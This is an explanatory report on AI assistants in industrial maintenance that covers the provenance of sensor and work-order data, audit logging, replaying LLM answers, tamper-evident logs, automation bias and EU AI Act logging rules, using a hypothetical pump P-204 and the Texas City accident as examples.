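Work orders depend on what people remember and have time to type. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) uses real records from eleven chillers. The work orders had no failure labels, and their descriptions were often full of jargon and potentially incomplete. To make them usable, Zhou and Patel created 137 failure and maintenance codes in seven categories, using language models and an international standard, then assigned codes to the old work orders.

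Such codes make it possible to count similar repairs, but they are interpretations added later. If an assistant cites one, the provenance record should mark it as inferred and link to the technician's original words. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a guess about what "brg chng" means for the technician's own diagnosis.

Wrong dates can also make events appear in the wrong order. One function Zhou and Patel built classifies whether one maintenance event came before, after or during another, so that engineers can see whether certain alerts tend to precede failures. If a technician repairs a pump on Monday but enters the job on Friday with Friday's date, an alert on Wednesday will appear to have come before the repair.

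The claim that technicians last greased P-204's bearing 14 months ago could be wrong in either direction. A technician may have greased it while replacing the seal in February 2026 but recorded only the seal, in which case the true figure is nine months. Or someone may have closed the September 2025 work order without doing the job, in which case the bearing was last greased before then.

The CSB found that the Texas City maintenance system let staff close a work order even if the work was not complete. Plant records contained several closed work orders for the tower's second high-level alarm, but maintenance workers said they had never completed the repairs. One of these work orders showed no labour or materials. An assistant could flag closed work orders like that one, although some genuine jobs, such as a quick adjustment, may also have no labour or materials recorded.

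Signed checklists were no more reliable. A supervisor initialled the startup procedure to confirm that technicians had checked the alarms and instruments, although they had not tested most of the alarms. If asked whether the instruments were ready, an AI assistant could have cited his initials as evidence that they were.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to include more information about the reading in the citation. For P-204's vibration, the citation could include the quality code of every reading, the date and result of the sensor's last calibration, the compression settings and the largest likely clock error. A reader could then see, for example, that the sensor was two years overdue for calibration.

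This would not necessarily have helped at Texas City. The transmitter was working, so a quality code based on its signal could well have been "good". The data sheet that technicians should have used to calibrate it dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid for a different process. A recent calibration based on that sheet could have left the same error in place. The citation should therefore include the reference value as well as the date, and someone has to compare that value with the liquid now in the tower.

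Citing a sensor's reading doesn't show whether the reading is wrong, but a second sensor can reveal an error. If two sensors measure the same pressure and are each rated accurate to within 0.1 bar, readings that differ by more than 0.2 bar mean that at least one sensor is faulty. The two readings alone don't show which one, so plants may add a third sensor and use the middle value.

But the sensors have to be independent in practice. The Texas City tower had a transmitter, a separate alarm and a sight glass through which operators could see the liquid. On the day of the accident, the transmitter gave misleading readings, the alarm did not sound and the glass was too dirty to read. Leaking isolation valves had prevented technicians from properly repairing any of the three while the unit was running. During the shutdown, technicians replaced the valves for the transmitter and the glass, but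 nobody recalibrated the transmitter or cleaned the glass.

Mass and energy balances use the laws of physics to compare readings from different instruments, so they can catch errors that similar sensors share. In a water-cooled heat exchanger, the heat the water gains should roughly equal the heat the hot fluid loses. If 10 kilograms of water a second warm up by 5°C, the water gains about 210 kilowatts (10 × 4.19 × 5). If the hot-side readings imply a loss of 300 kilowatts, either an instrument is wrong or heat is escaping.

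A balance can't detect an error smaller than the combined uncertainty of its meters. If two flow meters both read about 20,000 barrels a day and each is accurate to 2%, their readings could differ by 800 barrels a day with no liquid accumulating. The discrepancy at Texas City was twenty times that, but a slow leak could easily go unnoticed. Data compression makes small discrepancies even harder to interpret. Thornhill and colleagues warn that the shift it causes in the mean could look like a leak. They recommend calculating balances from the original data, which an assistant can't do if it can query only a compressed archive.

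Finally, an assistant can decline to answer when the data are thin, as Condition Insight does with its Not Enough Data category, but engineers then have to review those assets by hand. Practitioners told O'Donncha and colleagues that a manual review takes about 20 to 30 minutes per asset, compared with 15 to 30 seconds for the system. If the system declined to assess 300 of 1,500 assets, engineers would need about 125 hours to review them at 25 minutes each.

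An assistant needs a rule for conflicting data as well as a rule for refusing when data are sparse. The transmitter on the Texas City tower gave a steady series of plausible readings for more than three hours, so refusing when data are sparse would not have prevented a wrong answer. With a rule for conflicting data, the assistant could have reported that the transmitter read 78%, that far more liquid had entered the tower than had left it since 09:51, and that the true level was therefore unknown.

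## Reconstructing an answer after the event

Suppose the shift keeps pump P-204 running on the assistant's advice and the bearing seizes on Thursday 12 November 2026, a day before the Friday given in the answer. The plant replaces the bearing. In November 2028 a similar pump fails and injures a technician, and an investigator wants to know what the assistant told the shift in 2026, and why. By then the engineer who asked may have left, the historian may hold different data for the same dates, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The investigator has to rely on the audit trail, a time-ordered log of inputs, outputs and actions.

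### What the plant must have kept

| Item | What the investigator can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Question, user and time | Whether the shift asked about running until Friday or only about the noise |
| Tool calls | Which records the assistant looked up, and which lookups failed |
| Retrieved data | Which readings and work orders came back |
| Full prompt | What else the model had to work from, including its instructions |
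| Versions of the model, prompt template and retrieval code | Which software produced the answer |
| Settings | How much chance was involved in the wording |
| Raw output and displayed text | Whether software changed the reply before the engineer saw it |
| Checks and their results | Whether the answer passed, or someone overrode a failure |
| Action taken | Who decided to keep the pump running, and when |

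*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, recommends logging retries and rejected outputs as well as final answers, because a log of final answers alone often hides the point where a run could have gone differently. Suppose the model's first reply about P-204 gave Thursday as the limit but lacked a required field, so the software asked again and got Friday. The investigator would want to see the first reply. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging also covers retries and fallbacks.

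Answers that pass the checks need logging as much as those that fail. The safety gate in Shyalika and colleagues' system logs failures, but the workers on shift would normally have acted on an answer that passed.

A log entry that gives only "GPT-4o" doesn't identify the exact model, because OpenAI lists two dated versions of it. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise plants to give the AI system its own identity in the logs, separate from those of users and other machines. If the assistant queries the historian under the engineer's account, nobody can later tell which of them looked at the vibration data.

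### A replay produces a new answer

The log shows what the assistant told the shift. Running the model again can't show this, because it produces a new answer. A replay is more useful for investigating why the assistant gave the original answer. For example, the investigator could add the pump's speed log to the original prompt and see whether the diagnosis changes. Hydari and Iqbal note that even an approximate replay requires the original context, tool results and settings.

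A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is the temperature setting. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the most likely token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.45 at 2. Without knowing the temperature, the investigator can't tell whether "Friday" was nearly certain or one of several likely words.

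The software then usually draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 to choose the token. If "Friday" covers the range from 0 to 0.55 and "Thursday" covers the rest, a draw of 0.50 gives "Friday". A program that starts from the same seed draws the same numbers, so in principle the whole answer is repeatable. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the most probable token.

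Running a model again at temperature zero may not reproduce its original answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test that gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

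Rounding can change a language model's answer because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. In a language model, such a difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token then depends on different text.

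A server normally processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The answer about P-204 could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server that morning, which the plant's log is unlikely to show. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used server program, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5%).

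Engineers can keep the order of addition constant, but this slows the system down. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, but a separate batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed a constant order to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly used the technique for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since become much smaller. Xin and colleagues' method takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

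Repeatability holds only for a fixed set-up, including the server software's version and the type of chip, and it also depends on the model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of two common server programs. On a small Llama model, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every test. On a small Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. In one configuration, only 5 of 384 comparisons matched between scores computed while the model wrote a text and scores computed when it read the same text back. An investigator who fed a logged answer back to the model to see how probable each word had been would have this problem. The tests compared scores bit by bit, and many mismatches would be too small to change a word. Qin and colleagues' own server program matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

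A single replay is therefore weak evidence about the log. If the original answer had been one of the eight with "New York City", a replay would probably not have matched the log, even though the log was genuine. It is better to replay the question many times and report the spread of answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures stability across 12 runtime configurations. Even then, an answer that appears 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 replays (0.95²⁰).

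### When the vendor retires the model

By 2028 the investigator may be unable to rerun the question on the model that answered it. Shyalika and colleagues tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, and requests to it now fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, three months after announcing the shutdown. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, available until at least 9 November 2027, which is only a year after the assistant's answer.

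An investigator can't count on regaining access to a retired model. Anthropic preserves the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its retired models, but only hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, but only in some cases.

Providers may also remove settings that were used to produce an answer. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now returns an error. A log may therefore correctly record a temperature of zero even though nobody can set the temperature any more.

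A plant that runs an open-weight model on its own server can archive the weights and the server software. To replay an answer exactly in 2028, it would also need a compatible chip. Even without one, the investigator could use the weights to test how the same model responds to changed evidence.

### Pointers and copies

A log can store a copy of the evidence or only a pointer to it, such as a tag and time window. A pointer takes less space but depends on somebody else keeping the target unchanged. For example, OpenAI used to let customers store prompts on its servers and refer to them by identifier, but scheduled the feature to shut down on 30 November 2026. After the shutdown, a plant that had logged only the identifiers would need its own copy of the text to know what instructions the model had received.

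Plant records also change while their identifiers stay the same. When a network connection fails, instruments or local computers may store their readings and send them later, and the historian then fills the gap, a process called backfilling. Engineers correct readings after discovering a calibration error, and planners edit work orders after closing them.

The store that Shyalika and colleagues built for episode facts has the same weakness. If someone corrects the sensor data and runs the extraction program again, the new fact has the same identifier as the old one and replaces it if the user has turned on the overwrite option. The system's citation check would still pass, even though the cited fact would contain different numbers. The store records each fact's ingest time. If this is later than the answer, the investigator has reason to suspect a replacement but can't recover the old values.

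If the log holds a hash (a short code computed from a record's contents) from the time of the answer, an auditor can use it to check whether the record has changed since. If it has, the auditor needs a saved copy or an older version of the record to see what the assistant read.

### Event time and recording time

Databases can keep the older versions by storing two times for every value: when the event happened and when the database recorded it. Instead of overwriting a value, the database adds a row and marks the old one as replaced. Suppose P-204's records look like this in 2028:

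| Record | Event time | Value | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, hour 36 | 7 Nov 2026, 18:00 | 3.0 mm/s | 9 Nov 2026, 14:20 | – |
| Vibration, hour 72 | 9 Nov 2026, 06:00 | 3.5 mm/s | 9 Nov 2026, 06:00 | 2 Dec 2026, 10:00 |
| Vibration, hour 72 | 9 Nov 2026, 06:00 | 2.9 mm/s | 2 Dec 2026, 10:00 | – |
| Bearing greased | 2 Feb 2026 | Done with seal change | 20 Nov 2026, 09:15 | – |

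To see the records as they stood at time t, the investigator selects every row recorded at or before t and not yet replaced at t. Suppose the assistant answered at 08:10 on 9 November. At that time, the database had no reading for hour 36, and its last reading was 3.5 mm/s, 40% above the first reading of 2.5 mm/s. An ordinary query in 2028 returns 2.9 mm/s, a rise of only 16%, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that the assistant had made up its figure.

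The last row matters for assigning blame. Technicians greased the bearing in February, so the claim that they last did so 14 months ago was false. But nobody entered the job until 20 November, so the assistant could not have found it on the 9th.

The recording time must be when the reading entered the database the assistant queried. If the assistant queried a copy on the business network that updates every hour, a reading that reached the historian at 08:05 might not have been in the copy at 08:10.

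A copy of the retrieved data shows what the assistant received, but a database that stores both times also shows what the assistant could have retrieved and didn't, such as the pump's speed log.

### Detecting changes to the log

After an accident, somebody may have a motive to edit the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code; SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. With a sound function, a small change to the record produces a completely different code, and finding another record with the same code is impractical. In a chain, each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

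hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record and H is the hash function. A toy function shows how the chain works. Let each record be a number, start with h₀ = 1, and let hᵢ be the remainder when 7 × hᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ is divided by 101. Suppose someone later changes the second entry so that the assistant appears to have allowed only two days of running instead of four:

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
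|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vibration rise, 40% | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | Days the pump can run, 4 (edited to 2) | 30 | 28 |
| 3 | Number of the shift's work order, 17 | 25 | 11 |

If the forger changes only the record, it no longer matches its stored hash of 30. If the forger also replaces that hash with 28, the third entry fails, because its hash should now be 11 but the log has 25. The toy function is easy to beat, because changing 4 to 105 would leave every hash the same, but SHA-256 has no known shortcut of that kind.

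A forger who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. The plant therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. The signature proves that the record existed by then. The authority sees only the hash, so the plant reveals no process data. Someone can still edit an entry undetected until the next timestamp. If the plant gets a timestamp every midnight, someone could alter Monday's answer undetected on Monday evening, but a change made after the bearing seizes on Thursday would be detectable.

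Checking one entry in a chain against the last hash means working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this check faster. With four records, the software hashes each one to get A, B, C and D, hashes A with B and C with D, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the plant supplies that record, hash D, and the combined hash of A and B. The investigator recomputes the root from these and compares it with the timestamped one. For 4,096 records, the proof needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes with SHA-256, and the plant doesn't have to disclose any other record. Someone could still guess a short record, such as a yes or no, by hashing the possibilities. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

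Chaining and timestamping a log doesn't show that a record was true when it entered the log. At Texas City, such a log would have preserved the false level readings. The hashes also can't reveal an answer that the software never logged. Numbering every question at the screen where the engineer types it would help, because an unlogged question would leave a gap in the numbers.

### How much storage this takes

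Suppose the engineers at one plant ask 200 questions a day, or 73,000 a year. Each question leads to five calls to the model, with 80 kilobytes of text per call, and uses 72 hours of readings from ten tags. Each stored reading takes 16 bytes.

| What the plant stores | Per year |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tool calls and answers | 29 GB |
| Copied telemetry, one reading a minute | 50 GB |
| Copied telemetry, one reading a second | 3.0 TB |
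| One SHA-256 hash per question | 2.3 MB |
| Weights of one 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each | 140 GB |

Even the largest of these fits on a single modern hard disk, but copying the telemetry for every answer is wasteful because many questions will cover the same machines and days. Keeping every reading from 5,000 tags at one a second would take about 2.5 TB a year, less than the copies would. A plant with data that dense would do better to keep one full archive, with both event and recording times, and log the exact query for each answer. The archive has to receive the readings before the historian compresses them, and the assistant has to read from it. At one reading a minute, the copies are small enough that the plant may as well keep them.

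### Where the log is kept

The parts of the log are hard to bring together because the historian and alarm server are on the operational network, while the assistant and CMMS are often on the business side. Each system may log its part of a run with its own clock. A run number attached to every query would let the investigator match these entries without relying on the clocks.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of the operational network so that the AI system has no standing access to that network. Where data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through audited staging buffers (holding areas for data in transit). A log of what left the buffer and when would supply the recording times for the business-side copy. With a strictly one-way link, however, the receiving computer can't request that lost data be resent. The sender can number each batch and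 include a count of its readings, so that the receiver can at least detect what is missing.

An assistant on an isolated server can't contact a timestamp authority directly. The plant could send one hash a day out through the one-way link, and someone on the business side could get it timestamped. If site policy forbids that, an operator could copy the hash's 64 characters into a paper logbook. Copying by hand is clumsy, but a logbook is much harder to alter unnoticed than a file.

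The log is sensitive. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that plant diagrams and logic retain their value to attackers, and that pressures and flow rates can reveal what a company is doing. They add that training a model on such short-lived measurements can preserve them for longer. A log of prompts also preserves them, along with the names of the engineers who asked. The draft standard that VDE summarises calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and limits outside access to recipients who can store them securely and delete them afterwards. If the plant hashes each record and chains the hashes, it can erase a record when the law allows and keep the hash, so the chain stays intact.

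A plant that uses an online model can't leave the logging to the vendor. OpenAI's abuse-detection logs may include prompts and responses, but by default OpenAI keeps them for no more than 30 days, so they would be gone long before the investigator asked for them. The vendor also has no record of what the shift did with the answer. The plant should save each prompt before sending it and each reply on arrival. It depends on its contract for details that only the vendor has, such as a change to the server software. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise including audit capabilities in the security clauses of cloud contracts.

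## Whether people check the evidence they are shown

An investigator in 2028 can use the audit trail for pump P-204, but the trail protects the pump in 2026 only if a person or program checks the evidence before the shift decides to keep the pump running. Most research on whether people check such evidence has tested students or members of the public on general questions. The studies most relevant to industrial plants used simulated control rooms and cockpits with older kinds of automation.

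### How often people open citations

In everyday use, people hardly ever open the sources that AI answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users and found that when a results page had an AI-written summary, they clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial.

People don't check much more when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates assessed answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most systems, usually rating them above 4 out of 5.

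*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Four of its answers came with links to sources. Participants opened a link in 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 of them never opened one.

People seem much more likely to check evidence when it is on the same screen as the AI's answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight disputed claims, with two evidence documents for each claim in the same window. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents every time, and only three people opened none. The task probably also encouraged checking, since participants had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to do. Written explanations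 reduced checking. When the AI gave only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% when it also gave an explanation.

### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, randomly assigned 303 people to see chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were random ones taken from other people's questions. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Five citations had no more effect than one.

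Participants checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, even though checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They trusted checked answers less than unchecked ones. Checked answers with random citations scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People may have noticed the bad citations when they saw the addresses, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

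In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of AI answers. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each citation supported its claim. Users' preferences were associated with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This is a correlation, and the answers with irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

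Specialists seem less easily swayed by citations. The researchers who compared answers to scientific questions for *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 of those comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found a slight preference for fewer citations from a wider range of sources. An engineer who knows P-204 may behave more like these researchers than like the public, but may have less time to check citations during a shift.

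### Whether evidence helps people catch errors

Sources help people catch AI errors, but people still miss many. In the experiment with the fictional AI, when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants answered correctly 21.8% of the time without sources and 31.8% with them. An explanation without sources lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. When sources were available for a wrong answer, participants who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful and might have done better anyway.

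Warren and colleagues found that people accepted 35.7% of the AI's wrong verdicts, even though most had opened the evidence. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that marks the evidence for an answer on the web page. Across 92 users, the extension raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds. Users still misjudged 30% of wrong answers with the extension, down from 40% without it.

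People who trust an AI's answers less don't always treat them more carefully. The 26 researchers who tried *PaperTrail*, the interface that matches each claim to its evidence, trusted the AI's answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much. The paper attributes this to time pressure, slow responses and a complicated display, all of which an engineer on shift might also face.

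### Automation bias in cockpits and control rooms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, for example by keeping P-204 running because of a wrong forecast. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem, such as a hot bearing, because the machine didn't flag it.

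Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flights of five other indicators of a fire. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, though, so adding a signature box at a plant may not have the same benefit. Pilots in the study were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

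The best evidence on process control comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The experimenters trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. They gave 42 of the students software that diagnosed each fault, and warned them to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses the software gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without the software, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

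Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the software's error and asked what the students had seen. Eleven of these students had followed the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five couldn't recall them correctly. Three said a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. An audit trail that records an engineer opening the vibration plot is therefore weak evidence that the engineer took in what it showed.

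The software was still useful overall. Students who had it were right about nearly every fault it diagnosed correctly, while those without it averaged 91%. Let p be the share of the software's diagnoses that are wrong. If students catch 57% of those (24 of 42) and then find the right fault, their accuracy is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.57 = 1 − 0.43p

By this estimate, the aid improves on the unaided accuracy of 0.91 unless more than about 21% of its diagnoses are wrong. The comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which would be unwise for a pump that cools a reactor.

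Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. It found much weaker evidence, or none, in studies of experts doing realistic work.

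Effort also affects whether people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students similarly opened 98% of the necessary readings for simple faults and 91% for the most complex. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI.

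### How much time checking takes

The manual review time of 20 to 30 minutes reported by O'Donncha and colleagues consists of about 5 minutes in the CMMS, 10 in the building management system and 10 to 15 in other tools, which actually adds up to 25 to 30. The calculation below uses 25 minutes for a manual review, half a minute for the system to write its answer and one minute for an engineer to read it. If the engineer then checks n claims at c minutes each, the total time in minutes is

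1.5 + n × c

The value of c depends on where the evidence is. One minute is plausible if the evidence is next to the claim, since *PageGuide* users took 67 seconds. Two minutes is plausible if it is behind a link, because people who opened sources in the fictional-AI experiment took 2.11 minutes per question. An engineer who has to search the original system might need five minutes, as for the CMMS. The first two figures come from general questions, so they are only rough guides for plant data.

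For an answer with five claims, like the one about P-204, the minutes saved out of 25 are:

| What the engineer checks | Evidence beside the claim | Evidence behind a link | Evidence in the original system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| All five claims | 18.5 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| The two decisive claims | 21.5 | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| All claims in a random tenth of answers | 23.0 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

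An engineer who checks every claim still keeps almost four-fifths of the time saving if the evidence is on screen. If they have to find each record in the original system, checking everything takes longer than doing the review by hand.

A claim is decisive if the engineer would act differently if it were false. For P-204, the decisive claims are that the bearing is degrading and that the pump can run until Friday. One minute is an optimistic estimate for checking the second claim, because it depends on a risk model and a risk limit.

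Checking a random sample adds few hours in the table, but it also catches few errors. Suppose 30 of 1,500 answers contain a serious error and engineers catch 70% of the errors in the answers they check. With evidence on screen, checking every claim takes an extra 125 hours and catches 21 errors. Checking a random tenth of the answers takes 12.5 hours and catches about two. Both take about six hours per error caught, so sampling saves time only by leaving more errors in place. Sampling is more useful for finding out whether the assistant makes serious errors at all, since the chance that the sample contains none of the 30 faulty answers is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

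Checking the two decisive claims in every answer takes 50 hours. If every serious error affects one of those claims, this check also catches 21 serious errors, at 2.4 hours per error. It is the best use of limited time as long as engineers can tell which claims are decisive.

None of these checks reliably reveals a record the answer left out, such as the log showing that operators had raised the pump's speed. An engineer reviewing the pump manually might find it, but O'Donncha and colleagues report that engineers can regularly review only a small fraction of assets this way. In 100 hours, an engineer could review 240 assets manually, or about 920 with the system while checking every claim against on-screen evidence. Many of those extra assets would otherwise get no review.

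### False assurance and discoverable errors

The experiments are strong evidence that citations can create false assurance. People trust an answer more because it has citations, seldom open them, and often miss the error when they do. The shift crew might have questioned the claim that P-204 could run until Friday if it had no source, but accepted it with a link to a risk model.

A citation can be useful even if most readers don't check it, because a colleague, an auditor or a program can use it to find an error that the first reader missed. Onweller and colleagues, for example, could measure how often web pages supported AI-written reports only because the reports cited those pages. If each of 20 readers independently had a 10% chance of checking an answer, the chance that at least one would check it is 88%. But perhaps only two people will read the P-204 answer before Friday, and then the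 chance is 19%. An auditor who finds the error in 2028 can help prevent the next failure, but by then it will be too late to save this bearing.

The evidence on trust favours the first argument, but plants should still include citations. In the fictional-AI experiment, adding sources to unexplained answers made people less likely to accept wrong ones, even though most participants never clicked the sources. Those sources were real and relevant, however, unlike many of the citations AI systems produce. A plant can't assume that readers will check citations, so it should arrange for someone or something else to check them.

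### Display and review designs

**Showing a plot beside each claim** has the best direct support, from the studies in which evidence on the same screen led to more checking or better accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI was easier than doing the task alone. A plot can make checking easier because an engineer can see a rising trend faster than they can calculate it.

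The plot has to give enough context without obscuring the relevant data. For P-204, an axis from 2.4 to 3.6 mm/s would make the rise look alarming, and one from 0 to 20 would nearly hide it. Showing the previous month's average of 3.2 and the alarm limit of 4.5 would help more than either range. For text records, eight people who tested the system in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) judged its short extracts to contain the right amount of information 82% of the time, but found long ones hard to interpret without highlighting. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting cut checking time by nearly 25%, but warns that it can also lead people to trust wrong answers.

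**Showing contrary evidence first** addresses omissions, which a plot of the cited readings can't reveal. The engineer would see the steady bearing temperature and the increase in pump speed before reading that the bearing was failing. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes a similar approach, using "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a conclusion) and prompts for reflection to slow operators down. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Earlier research found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. *VArify* (2026), a tool for checking AI answers about food science, showed evidence before the answer in six test sessions. This prompted some participants to inspect the evidence, but others had trouble interpreting it or navigating the tool. Showing contrary evidence first also works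 only if the assistant finds the contrary records.

**Automatic checks before display** don't depend on anyone's attention. Software can confirm that the cited records exist, recalculate the 40% rise and rerun the searches for alarms and greasing jobs. The engineer then has to judge only the diagnosis and the forecast, which takes 3.5 minutes if the evidence is on screen. These checks can't detect a faulty sensor or show whether a 40% rise is enough to diagnose wear. A green tick could also give the same false assurance as a citation, so the label should describe the check, for example "values match the historian", rather than use a general word like "verified".

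The software should also hold back or flag answers that fail, but somebody has to review them. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, advises giving reviewers manageable workloads and the evidence behind each flag. If 11% of 1,500 answers failed, as in the IndustryAssetEQA tests, fully reviewing the failed answers at 6.5 minutes each would take about 18 hours.

A second reviewer makes sense when a wrong answer could injure someone. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss only 9%. Their misses are unlikely to be independent if the second person sees the assistant's answer and the first person's approval. Automation bias also affects two-person flight crews. The second reviewer should therefore diagnose the pump from the original records before seeing the answer. The students without software worked this way, and all but one of them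 avoided the error. At 25 minutes each, independent reviews of the most critical 5% of 1,500 assets would take about 31 hours.

A plant can also let engineers experience the assistant's mistakes in training, whichever design it chooses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 9 of 44 students who had never seen the software fail followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen it fail once. The earlier failure also reduced the students' trust, which slowly recovered over later correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost every necessary reading.

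## What AI law and official AI guidance require

The main law that might compel a plant to keep or show evidence is the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI, and most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. It divides those duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A plant that buys an assistant is a deployer, while one that builds its own on a purchased language model is normally both provider and deployer.

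### What a high-risk system must log

A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The updated copy, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, has the same wording but later starting dates.

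The only list in Article 12 of what a system must log is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This comes close to requiring provenance. Article 12 has no such list for plant assistants, but a similar one for the answer about pump P-204 would include the time of the question, the historian searched, the vibration readings and the engineer who accepted the diagnosis.

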